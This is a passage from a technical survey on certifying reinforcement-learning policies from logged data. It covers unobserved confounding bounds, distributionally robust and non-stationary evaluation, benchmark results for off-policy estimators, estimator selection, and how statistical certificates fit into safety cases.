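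*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula and an estimator for the sharp bound, which is the tightest bound valid under a given Γ. The method covers one decision with any number of distinct actions. Lower outcomes are better in the paper's set-up, so its upper bound applies to costs without a change of sign. A cruder method multiplies every weighted cost by Γ. In the example, the cruder bound reaches the limit at Γ = 1.36, while the sharp bound reaches it at Γ = 1.57. The paper's estimator has the lowest possible variance in large samples, but this large-sample result supports only an approximate certificate.

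Γ can't be determined from the log. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) bases the choice on policymakers' prior beliefs, and suggests comparing the bounds with those from another credible method if one exists. For a cost limit, it seems more useful to report the largest Γ at which the policy still passes and to ask people who know the old policy whether anything unrecorded could have affected its choices more than that Γ allows. The driver in the example could say whether ice more than halved the odds of going fast.

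### Confounding over several decisions

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show how quickly a weak confounder can ruin the estimate as episodes get longer. In their example, restated in terms of costs, a hidden coin flip determines whether the whole episode costs 1 or 0, regardless of the actions taken, so every policy has an expected cost of 0.5. The old policy chooses between two actions, taking the first with probability 0.55 if the episode will cost 1 and 0.45 if it will cost 0.

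If the new policy always takes the second action, most of the logged episodes that match it come from the harmless side of the coin. The estimate settles at 0.45 with one decision per episode, 0.12 with ten and 0.00004 with 50. Yet the hidden factor moves each probability by only ten percentage points, which is about Γ = 1.5 in Namkoong and colleagues' version of the model. Their version compares the odds under any two values of the hidden factor, instead of comparing one value with the average, so the same confounder gets a larger Γ. The ice, for example, would have a Γ of 3.9 instead of 2.25.

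One method gets usable bounds by assuming that the confounder affected only one known decision. In sepsis care, for example, a doctor may base the first antibiotic decision on unrecorded signs, while the team then follows a standard protocol based on recorded measurements. For each possible action at the confounded decision, the method fits a regression that weights errors on the unfavourable side Γ times as heavily. This pulls the prediction towards the worst outcomes that the assumption allows.

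In a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions, Namkoong and colleagues compared giving antibiotics at the start with withholding them. The true confounding was Γ = 5. Their bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better for any Γ up to 5.6, whereas the cruder method of multiplying weighted rewards by Γ or 1/Γ could not show this at Γ = 1.75. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, a confounder with Γ = 2 caused the ordinary estimate to rank the worse of two treatment plans higher, and the new bounds showed that this ranking was unreliable.

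These results concern which of two policies is better, and that can be easier to determine than whether one of them meets a fixed limit. The bounds are valid only in large samples and inherit the variance of importance weights. Namkoong and colleagues found estimation difficult beyond about ten decisions.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow confounding at every decision of an endless process. They derive sharp bounds on the long-run average reward, but computing them is a hard optimization problem, so in practice they use approximations. They also assume that the occupancy ratio does not depend on the hidden factor. This holds if the factor, such as a gust of wind, is drawn afresh at every step. They warn that without some such restriction, the bounds might have to be "exponentially conservative".

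Kallus and Zhou also allow the confounder to be a fixed trait of each person, which seems too permissive. A trait that changes which treatments someone receives will usually also change which states that person visits in the log, so the occupancy ratio depends on the trait. Bruns-Smith treats lasting traits as a separate and much harder problem, because they leave the recorded state without the Markov property.

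For confounders drawn afresh at each step, Bruns-Smith computes the worst case backwards, one decision at a time, and tightens it further if experts can limit how much the hidden factor affects the next state. To compare the two approaches, Bruns-Smith confounded only the first decision:

| Task | Estimated reward, ignoring confounding | Lower bound, factor redrawn each step | Lower bound of Namkoong and colleagues |
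|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 8 decisions | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |
| Mountain car, 20 decisions | −15.7 | −16.0 | −64.5 |

The methods measure Γ differently, but the wide bounds were still unusable on these two tasks when Bruns-Smith gave both methods the same value. The narrower bounds are valid only if the hidden factor is new at every step. Oil-price shocks may be new at each interest-rate decision, but an undiagnosed chronic illness persists from one treatment decision to the next. Bruns-Smith therefore considers the assumption unreasonable for many medical applications. Namkoong and colleagues' bounds allow lasting factors, but extending them to even two to five confounded decisions leads to optimization problems that their method can't solve.

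## When deployment differs from the log

A log covers only the environment that produced it, even when its probabilities are correct and there are no hidden factors. The new policy will run later, and often somewhere else.

Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, distinguish covariate shift, where the mix of people or situations changes, from concept drift, where the results of a given action in a given situation change. A certificate also depends on whether the change follows a trend and whether the recorded cost still means the same thing.

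| Change | Example | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what arrives | More icy roads | How the mix varied in the past, for comparison with new arrivals |
| How the environment responds | Worn brakes | Differences between past places or periods, but no change that came after logging |
| Drift over time | Collisions become more common each month | A trend, if the episodes carry dates |
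| Meaning of the cost label | Drivers stop reporting minor collisions | Usually nothing |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how the problem can arise with labels. The method trains a cost model on people's judgments of which of two responses is more harmful, then approves a language model only if its average score passes a Seldonian safety test. The guarantee covers that score, on prompts from one fixed distribution. If people's views of harm changed, the guarantee would still hold for the score, but the score would be a less accurate measure of harm. The judgments also determine only the differences between scores, because adding the same constant to every score fits them equally well. Retraining the cost model may therefore change how much harm the same numerical limit permits.

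### The worst case within a set distance

Distributionally robust evaluation considers every distribution within a chosen divergence of the logged one and reports the highest expected cost. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖P₀) = E_P[ln(P / P₀)],

which is zero when the two distributions agree. Let P₀ be the distribution of the new policy's cost c in the logged environment, and let ρ be the radius, the largest divergence allowed. The worst case is the maximum of E_P[c] over all P with D(P‖P₀) ≤ ρ.

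This search over all nearby distributions reduces to a search over one number, α > 0. Let P_α be the distribution that multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(c/α) / Z, where Z = E₀[e^(c/α)] makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting P_α into the definition of the divergence gives

D(P‖P_α) = D(P‖P₀) − E_P[c]/α + ln Z.

A divergence is never negative, so for every P in the ball

E_P[c] ≤ α ln Z + α D(P‖P₀) ≤ α ln E₀[e^(c/α)] + αρ.

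Each α gives a valid upper limit, and the analyst takes the lowest. If the divergence of P_α from P₀ is exactly ρ, both inequalities become equalities for P = P_α, so the limit equals the worst case.

In the fast/slow example, the new policy's cost is 1 with probability 0.11. With a radius of 0.01, the best α is about 2.45, and the worst case is

2.45 × ln(0.89 + 0.11 × 1.504) + 2.45 × 0.01 ≈ 0.157,

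which is over the limit of 0.15.

| Radius | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.110 |
| 0.001 | 0.124 |
| 0.0074 | 0.150 |
| 0.01 | 0.157 |
| 0.1 | 0.272 |
| 0.2 | 0.350 |

For small radii, the increase is roughly proportional to the square root of the radius, so even a tiny radius has a noticeable effect. The worst case is slightly too pessimistic here because it also raises the share of fast decisions, which the policy sets, from 40% to 41.7%. Holding the share at 40% gives 0.155.

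To estimate the worst case from a log, Blanchet and colleagues replace E₀[e^(c/α)] with the self-normalized average Σ w e^(c/α) / Σ w. (They work with rewards, so their signs are reversed.) *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, Mao and colleagues, 2022) shows that ordinary weighting fails here. If the average weight is below e^(−ρ) (0.990 for a radius of 0.01), the upper limit falls towards minus infinity as α grows, and any policy would pass. This would happen in about a quarter of fast/slow logs with 1,000 decisions.

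Kallus and colleagues also allow for unknown logging probabilities. They first find a rough value of α and then fit two regressions at that value, so their doubly robust estimate doesn't need a separate model of e^(c/α) for every α. They tested this in simulations with five actions and radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With 10,000 or more records, their estimate with fitted probabilities was about as accurate as methods that used the true ones. With a small log, a large radius and unknown probabilities, it could be less stable than weighting alone. Both papers cover single decisions, and their guarantees for evaluating a policy hold only in large samples.

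A KL ball also leaves out any outcome that has zero probability in the logged distribution. A log without collisions therefore gives an upper limit of zero on the expected collision cost at every radius, as it did with CoinDICE. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos, 2023) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance between two outcomes is the difference in their costs, a radius of 0.02 can raise the expected cost by as much as 0.02, even when the log shows no collisions. However, Wasserstein methods generally take more computation.

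### One ball per episode or one per step

When an episode has several decisions, the analyst can put one ball around the distribution of whole episodes or a separate ball around each step. The divergence between two distributions of episodes is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. A radius of 0.01 for the whole episode therefore limits that sum to 0.01, while a radius of 0.01 at each of 50 steps allows it to reach 0.5.

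Suppose a fast/slow episode has 50 independent decisions, an expected cost of 5.5 and a limit of 7.5. With a single ball of radius 0.01 around the whole episode, the worst-case cost is about 5.8 and the policy passes, but with a ball of that radius at each step, it is 7.8 and the policy fails. Worn brakes affect every decision, so small changes at each step can add up to a change far outside a small ball around the episode.

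The gap widens when a change at one step affects later states. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, consider an environment whose next-state probabilities change by a total of at most ε between one episode and the next. If the expected rewards stay the same, a policy's value can change by up to

γRε / (1 − γ)²

per episode, where R is the largest reward and γ the discount. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is 9.9. All values lie between −100 and 100, so after 21 episodes this limit rules nothing out. Chandak and colleagues also give an example in which the change is exactly this large.

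### Choosing the radius

The analyst can't tell from the log how different the next environment will be, so they have to choose the radius. With the true cost of 0.11, a radius of 0.007 would result in approval and a radius of 0.008 in No Solution Found. The critics argue that a robust bound merely moves the uncertainty about deployment into this choice. Blanchet and colleagues accept that the choice is "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure".

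The radius in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (2019), like CoinDICE's, is calculated from the sample size and allows only for sampling error, not for differences between the log and deployment. For a typical log of 2,000 decisions and 95% confidence, it is about 0.001. It shrinks towards zero as the log grows, even though a larger log doesn't reduce those differences.

One way to choose the radius is to calibrate it on past shifts. Blanchet and colleagues used records of 180,002 voters in 101 Michigan cities, who had received either no letter or one of four letters urging them to vote. They repeatedly split the cities at random into groups of 20% and 80% and estimated the divergence between the two groups. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2. They also learned policies on all but one of the cities and tested them on the city left out. The reward was 1 for a vote, minus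 a charge for the treatment. At the 5th percentile of cities, a robust policy with a radius of 0.3 did better than the ordinary policy, scoring −0.068 compared with −0.110.

A radius of 0.2 would make certification impossible in the fast/slow example. Even a policy that always went slow, with a true cost of 0.05, would have a worst-case cost of 0.236. The radius is this large partly because the estimated divergence includes every recorded difference between cities, such as voters' ages, whether or not it affects the outcome. The divergence between the cost distributions alone can't be larger than the full divergence and is often much smaller. An analyst could therefore estimate the new policy's cost separately for each past region or season and set the radius based on how much those costs varied. This still assumes that the next shift will resemble earlier ones.

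Blanchet and colleagues also suggest treating robustness as insurance. The decision-maker sets how much expected reward to give up and takes the largest radius that gives up no more than that. This may suit a business entering a new market, but for a safety limit it gives the least protection where protection reduces expected reward the most, regardless of how much the environment is likely to change.

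The other reply is to report the smallest radius at which the certificate fails. Confounding bounds, which also take a worst case over a set, can be reduced to a single threshold in much the same way. With a yes-or-no cost, the analyst can calculate this radius by substituting the upper confidence bound for the unknown true cost. The normal approximation gave a bound of 0.125 for 2,000 decisions, so the certificate fails at a radius of about 0.0027. With the empirical Bernstein bound of 0.144, it fails at only 0.00014. The analyst can calculate the radius after seeing the data because, if the original bound holds, the worst-case bounds for all radii hold too.

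For a yes-or-no cost, the same result is easier to understand as a percentage. With a bound of 0.125, collisions could increase by 20% before the policy broke the limit, but with a bound of 0.144, by only 4%. Few people have any intuition about a divergence of 0.0027, but someone who knows the roads can judge whether a 20% increase is plausible.

### A change in the mix

An analyst who knows what kind of change to expect can consider a much smaller set of environments. Suppose the log records ice, a quarter of the roads are icy, and both policies ignore the ice. With the collision rates from the earlier ice example, the new policy's cost is 0.05 on dry roads and 0.29 on icy ones, so if a share i of the roads is icy, its cost is

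0.05 + 0.24i.

This gives 0.11 for the log and reaches the limit when about 42% of the roads are icy. A KL ball large enough to include that change has a radius of 0.066. Its worst case is 0.239, because the ball also includes every other change of the same size.

Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms from 2022, restricts the possible changes in this way for classifiers with fairness constraints. It assumes that only the distribution of one variable, such as race or sex, changes, and it doesn't need data from deployment. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, tried to reproduce the work. They summarize its main claim as being that the constraints hold with high confidence after such a shift, with no loss of performance if there is enough training data.

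The same idea works for a cost limit. If the icy share could be anywhere from a quarter to a third, the cost is highest at one third, where it is 0.13. With 2,000 decisions, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 0.148, so the policy passes. But this bound assumes that the collision rates on each kind of road stay the same, so it is not guaranteed to hold if the tyres wear out.

### Forecasting from a trend

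Suppose the new policy's cost would have risen steadily from 0.07 at the start of the log to 0.15 at the end. The average is still 0.11, so the policy passes under the usual bound even though its cost is about to exceed the limit. An analyst who fits a straight line to the weighted costs would see the rise, but the line's forecast for the end of the log has twice the standard error of the average. Half a log-length later, the standard error is 3.6 times that of the average. Even if the cost had stayed constant at 0.11, the forecast's upper bound at that point, from 2,000 decisions, would be about 0.165.

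Chandak and colleagues build a Seldonian algorithm called SPIN on such forecasts. It works as follows:

1. Use per-decision importance weights to estimate how the candidate policy would have performed in each past episode.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates and extend it to a future episode.
3. Flip the signs of the curve's errors at random, refit, and repeat many times to get a confidence interval. (This is the wild bootstrap.)
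4. Approve the candidate if, on the test data, its lower bound on future performance is above the upper bound for the existing policy.

For a cost limit, the last step would compare the candidate's upper bound on future cost with d.

They tested SPIN on a recommender system with seasonal tastes and on a diabetes simulator in which the patient's insulin sensitivity changed. The table shows how often the recommender system ended up with a worse policy than the existing one; the target was 5%. A speed of 0 means that users' tastes did not change.

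| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

Chandak and colleagues conclude that slow drift can be more deceptive than fast drift. The test that assumes no change failed most often when change was slow. Faster change made its estimates vary more and its bounds wider, so it kept the existing policy more often.

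SPIN went slightly over its target at the two higher speeds. Its intervals are valid only in large samples, and it reuses test data, as Daedalus2 does. It also assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the policy's own actions don't cause the change. Monitoring after deployment is needed to catch a sudden change after the log ends, such as damage to a robot.

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) uses recurring patterns instead of a trend. To estimate a policy's value next January, its method, OPFV, gives weight to records from past Januaries and uses a fitted model to adjust for other differences between the two dates. The estimate is biased only if the model gets those differences wrong. Finer categories, such as weeks instead of months, reduce the bias but leave fewer records in each category. If a log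 of 2,000 fast/slow decisions covers one year evenly, only about 167 fall in January, and the normal approximation gives an upper bound of about 0.16. We also can't tell from a one-year log how much one January differs from another.

In a simulation with eight seasons, OPFV used 1,000 records from one year to estimate values in the next. It was more accurate than methods that didn't account for the seasons, but when seasons explained a fifth or less of the expected reward, it did about as well as the others. Shimizu and colleagues also used it to learn policies from a month of video recommendations, then evaluated them on the following month. Over ten runs, the version that selected time categories automatically scored 1.67 (standard deviation 0.63), compared with 1.48 (0.31) for the best method that assumed no change, so the gap could easily be due to chance. OPFV produces point estimates,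 so a certificate would also need a confidence bound and an allowance for changes that don't follow the calendar.

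## How accurate the estimates and intervals are in benchmark tests

Benchmarks show how a method behaves with the models, sample sizes and policies that researchers actually use, where the assumptions behind its proofs may not hold. To score a method, a researcher has to know the target policy's true value.

### Finding the true value

Most benchmarks run the target policy many times in a simulator, average the results, and compare that average with estimates computed from another policy's log. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) ran each target policy 10,000 times, and *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) ran each at least 1,000 times. That many runs are enough to estimate average reward but not the rate of rare harms. If a policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 runs on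 average, 1,000 runs will include no disaster about 90% of the time.

Estimates can also be tested against a live experiment. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) published logs from ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese fashion retailer. For seven days in November 2019, the site switched at random between a policy that recommended items uniformly at random and one that favoured items with a good record of clicks. Researchers can use one policy's log to estimate the other's click rate, then compare the estimate with the rate the other policy actually achieved.

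### Good rankings and wrong approvals

Benchmarks usually report some of these measures:

- Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth.
- Rank correlation is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the right order and about 0 if the order is random.
- Regret is how much worse the policy with the best estimate is than the best policy available.
- Interval coverage and width show how often an interval contains the truth and how precise it is.

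For a certificate, the most important measure is the rate of false approval, which is how often a policy over the cost limit passes over repeated logs. The other measures can be a poor guide to it. Take five fast/slow policies with true costs of 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.20, and a limit of 0.15. Suppose the log is so large that sampling error is negligible, and three methods give these estimates:

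| Estimates, in the same order | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret | Dangerous policies approved | Acceptable policies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14 | 0.06 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.23, 0.26 | 0.06 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.028 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

The top two methods have identical scores for error, ranking and regret, but one approves both dangerous policies and the other approves neither. The method in the bottom row has the worst ranking score but gets every decision right. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise notes that an analyst who has chosen the best policy may still need an absolute measure of its quality to judge the cost and danger of deploying it.

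Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, give a similar example with rewards. Two estimators have the same mean squared error, rank correlation and regret, but one underestimates good policies and the other overestimates bad ones. Using the second estimator to pick three policies for a live trial would expose users to worse policies. They propose SharpeRatio@k, which is the true value of the best of the k chosen policies minus the old policy's value, divided by the standard deviation of the k true values. On seven control tasks, SharpeRatio@5 and rank correlation disagreed about the best estimator in 36 of 70 runs. *SCOPE-RL* (2023), an open-source library for learning and evaluating policies offline, includes such risk measures.

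SharpeRatio@k doesn't measure whether policies respect a cost limit, though. If three chosen policies all exceed the limit by the same amount, the standard deviation of their costs is zero. In another of Kiyohara and colleagues' examples, where the old policy is already good, choosing policies at random scores higher than using an estimator that consistently underestimates.

### Comparisons in simulators

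Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight environments, with horizons from 2 to 1,000 decisions. They counted how often each method's error came within 10% of the smallest. Among the methods they recommend, MAGIC (the blend of model-based and doubly robust estimates) combined with fitted Q evaluation did so most often, in 30% of conditions, so another method clearly beat it in the rest. Fitted Q evaluation alone reached 24%, and per-decision self-normalized weighting 5%.

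Long horizons made every method less accurate, especially those that use importance weights. Large differences between the two policies did too, and when data were also scarce, fitted models did better than weighting. When part of the state was hidden, as in the brake example, methods that combined a model with weights did much better than models alone.

Fu and colleagues used harder tasks, mostly with simulated robots, and between 10 and 96 target policies per task. In one group of tasks, they trained the target policies on the same data that the estimators used, so the log covered most situations those policies would lead to. In the other group, they trained the policies separately, and the logs came from sources such as human demonstrations and random exploration. Rank correlation was 0.69 in the first group and 0.25 in the second.

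When fitted Q evaluation did badly, it severely overestimated the value of poor policies. With a cost limit, making a poor policy look better than it is could lead to certifying one that exceeds the limit. One type of learned environment model instead failed by giving all the policies similar values.

The two studies disagree about environment models. Voloshin and colleagues argue against treating them as the default alternative to importance weighting, but in the easier tasks of Fu and colleagues, environment models did about as well as fitted Q evaluation. Importance weighting did poorly in those tasks, yet in a maze with a four-legged robot it was the only method whose rank correlation was consistently above zero. These results aren't a fair test of weighting with recorded probabilities, because Fu and colleagues chose to study logs without them, so the method had to use estimates. They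 also added artificial noise to target policies that always took the same action in a given state.

### A check against real clicks

The ZOZOTOWN logs do include action probabilities, and Saito and colleagues treat each recommendation as a single decision, so weighting is much easier. The table shows typical errors in estimating the random policy's click rate from the other policy's log, as a percentage of the true rate. The true rates were 0.35% for the all-items campaign and 0.51% for the men's campaign.

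| Method | All items, 10,000 records | All items, 300,000 records | Men's items, 10,000 records | Men's items, 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 54% | 14% | 72% | 15% |
| Fitted model alone | 23% | 29% | 60% | 15% |
| Doubly robust | 34% | 14% | 73% | 12% |
| Doubly robust, large weights shrunk | 22% | 9% | 73% | 9% |

With 300,000 records, shrinking the large weights gave the lowest error in every campaign. With 10,000, the fitted model alone was best for men's and women's items, but its typical error for men's items was still 60% of the true rate. A log of that size contains only about 67 clicks, and collisions in a safety problem could easily be rarer than clicks are here.

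The experiment compares offline estimates with what real users did, but it leaves out much of what makes deployment uncertain. Both policies ran on the same site in the same week, so the design ensured that deployment resembled the log, as the method requires.

### Horizons from 4 to 64

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) isolates the effect of horizon in a simulated home-visiting programme. A family is in one of five states of need, and the policy decides each period whether to visit. Because the environment is small, Rawat can compute the target policy's value exactly.

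The variance of the product weight rose from 2.8 at 4 decisions to 256 at 16 and 5.8 billion at 64. Each extra decision multiplied it by about 1.43. The variance of the ratio of state visits rose only from 0.13 to 6.3 over the same range. With 500 logged episodes of 64 decisions, the typical errors were:

| Method | Error relative to the true value |
|---|---|
| Fitted model | 3% |
| State-visit ratios | 13% |
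| Weighted doubly robust | 21% |
| Self-normalized weighting | 29% |
| Doubly robust | 124% |
| Per-decision weighting | 206% |
| Whole-episode weighting | 285% |

The fitted model did so well partly because it could represent the five-state environment exactly. Rawat also tested a wrong model, with 500 episodes of 16 decisions. Its root mean squared error was 0.41, against 0.78 for a doubly robust estimate that combined a wrong model with correct probabilities. A benchmark that scores only squared error would therefore rank the wrong model higher, even though it gives the worse certificate. The wrong model overestimated the reward by 0.38 on average, while the doubly robust estimate had almost no bias. The wrong model's estimates also varied little from log to log, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so a 95% lower bound on reward computed from that spread would be too high in about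 72% of logs.

### Tests of intervals and cost bounds

Rawat also tested 95% intervals, using 1,000 episodes of eight decisions and 1,000 repetitions. The intervals contained the true value 94.3% of the time for whole-episode weighting, 95.3% for per-decision weighting and 94.5% for the doubly robust estimate. For whole-episode weighting, the true value fell outside one end of the interval 2.0% of the time and outside the other 3.7%, instead of 2.5% for each. A certificate uses only one end, so its error rate could be about 50% higher than intended even when the two-sided coverage is close to 95%.

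Coverage is unlikely to stay this good at longer horizons. At 64 decisions, the weight variance estimated from even 100,000 simulated episodes was smaller than the one for 32 decisions, although the true variance is about 80,000 times larger. Standard errors computed from 1,000 such episodes would be far too small.

Intervals from real medical logs can be accurate and still not show which policy is better. Rawat describes an evaluation based on HeartSteps, a trial of phone messages that encourage people to walk, with usable data from 37 participants. Sending messages only when people were at home or work had the highest estimated reward. But when this policy was compared with sending no messages and with sending them whenever possible, both intervals for the difference in reward included zero.

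Voloshin, Fu, Saito and their colleagues measure the accuracy of reward estimates, and Kiyohara and colleagues also measure the reward of the selected policies. None of these comparisons evaluates upper bounds on cost or measures how often a policy that exceeds the limit is approved. Papers that propose a new bound often test how frequently it fails, but each chooses its own tasks, which makes the results hard to compare.

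A benchmark for certificates would need a different design, with some target policies just over the cost limit, because policies far over it are easy to reject. It would also need many more repetitions than the ten logs per condition that Voloshin and colleagues used. With ten logs, a bound that fails 20% of the time would show no failures about 11% of the time. Measuring a 5% error rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 logs.

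### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

No estimator is the most accurate in every test, so the analyst has to choose one, along with settings such as the size of a neural network. The settings can affect accuracy as much as the choice of estimator. Saito and colleagues varied how strongly their best estimator shrank large weights, and in one test the worst setting had nearly four times the error of the best. An automatic tuning rule chose a setting with 32% more error than the best one.

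Analysts use off-policy evaluation to tune the algorithms that learn policies, but the evaluation method itself also needs tuning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*.

Comparing candidates on held-out data, as in ordinary prediction, can pick the wrong cost-to-go function if each prediction is compared with the cost incurred plus the next prediction. Suppose a car's brakes fail at the first of two decisions with probability 0.1. The second decision costs 1 if they have failed and nothing otherwise, so the true expected cost is 0.1. The correct function predicts 0.1 at the start, 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise. Its squared errors add up to 0.09 on average, because the prediction of 0.1 is compared with either 1 or 0. A wrong function that predicts 0.05 at the start, 0.5 after a failure and 0.05 otherwise has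 a total of only 0.0475. The comparison would therefore select the wrong function, which predicts half the true expected cost.

Liu and colleagues' method, LSTD-Tournament, avoids squaring these errors. Like the kernel Bellman intervals, it relies on the correct function's errors averaging zero in every state. It multiplies each candidate's errors by every candidate's predictions, averages each set of products, and picks the candidate whose largest average is closest to zero. In the brake example, the correct function scores zero and the wrong one about 0.05. The guarantee assumes that one candidate is exactly right.

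van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, drop that assumption. They multiply the errors by differences between candidates and subtract a penalty. Their theorem limits how much worse the chosen function can be than the best one available, but the limit includes constants that an analyst can't compute from the log. It also offers little protection if every candidate is poor.

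The tournament methods were tested on 220 combinations of robot task, dataset and target policy from the benchmark of Fu and colleagues, with 60 versions of fitted Q evaluation to choose from each time. They all had an average error of about 0.6 times the gap between the values of the worst and best policies, compared with 0.73 for squared error. This is an improvement, but anyone who knew those two values could keep every error to at most 0.5 times the gap by always guessing the midpoint.

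Other approaches have different weaknesses:

- SLOPE, the method in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020), starts with the least biased estimator and moves to more biased but less variable ones for as long as their confidence intervals overlap. It had the best overall results across 106 test conditions. As with MAGIC, however, wide intervals can hide a large bias.
- *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning* (2024) learns from artificial problems with known answers which estimator is likely to do best. This works only if the new log resembles those problems.
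- *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) corrects for choosing and evaluating a model on the same data, so a log of single decisions doesn't have to be split. It proves that the estimates converge to the right values, which is not enough for an exact bound.

When certifying a policy, the analyst should use training data to choose the estimator, as well as the policy itself. Any of these methods can then supply the cost model for an exact doubly robust bound, and a poor choice only widens that bound. Bounds that require the fitted functions to be correct can be invalid if the choice is poor.

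## What a statistical certificate contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). International regulation now requires such an argument before an automated vehicle can get type approval (*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, 2025). A statistical certificate can support one claim in a safety case, namely that a policy's expected cost is within a limit. Other parts of the case have to show why that cost and that limit are the right ones.

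### Where the certificate fits

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) divides safety assurance into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. In its example of a small delivery vehicle, a hazard study finds that about 20 time steps in an unsafe zone could damage the goods. The engineers turn this and other findings into numerical requirements, and a separate team then plans how to verify them. A certificate belongs to the verification stage, so it takes the cost limit from the earlier stages as given. That limit needs careful wording. As printed, one requirement is that the vehicle will not collide "with probability of 0.1", which read literally would allow collisions on 90% of missions.

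A reader of the case also has to decide how much confidence to place in each claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument about cyberattacks that had seven necessary components. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component.

By the same arithmetic, an analyst who is 95% sure of each of a certificate's six premises is only 74% sure that all six hold, if the doubts are independent. Adding δ = 0.05 to the remaining 26% gives a chance of up to 31% of approving a policy over the cost limit. Lowering δ to 0.001 reduces this only to 27%, so the analyst would do better to check the premises than to ask for a smaller δ.

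### Other sources of evidence

| Evidence | What it needs | Who meets the new policy first |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate from a log | The six premises | Nobody |
| Formal verification | An accurate model of the environment | Nobody |
| Test runs in a simulator | A simulator that resembles reality | Nobody |
| Test runs in the real environment | A way to limit the damage | Everyone in the test |
| Staged rollout | The ability to stop between stages | A small group, then larger ones |
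| Monitoring after release | Harm that shows up in time to act | Everyone |

Only the certificate from a log provides evidence from the real environment before anyone is exposed to the new policy.

Test runs need no importance weights. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use them to judge policies from outside vendors whose workings the buyer can't inspect. They run 10,000 simulated episodes in each setting, and count an episode as a failure if it misses its goal or its cost exceeds 100. With k failures in n episodes, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is the p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

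Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (n choose j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ.

A policy passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. GS and colleagues trained four policies on each of three robot tasks, and only two of the twelve passed when tested without added noise. In a driving task, one policy missed its goal in 1.6% of episodes and exceeded the cost budget in 3.0%. It would have passed on either measure alone, but its combined failure rate was 4.6%, with an upper bound of 5.1%. An exact bound covers only the conditions in which the policy ran. One of the two passing policies failed in 2.9% of episodes under normal conditions and in 39% when its sensor readings had 5% noise.

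GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible. This breaks the guarantee unless the analyst corrects for the repeated checks. At 90% confidence, a policy passes with no failures in 45 episodes, one failure in 77, two in 105 or three in 132. If the analyst checks at all four points, a policy with a true failure rate of 5% passes about 20% of the time instead of 10%. A betting bound avoids this problem because it holds at every sample size at once.

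Formal verification can prove that a system never enters an unsafe state, but classical methods require knowledge of the environment's dynamics, as Prashant and Easwaran (2026) point out in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*. Their method instead samples runs and must assume that these are representative of deployment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment. If that description omits brake wear, for example, the proof does not show that a car is safe once its brakes are worn.

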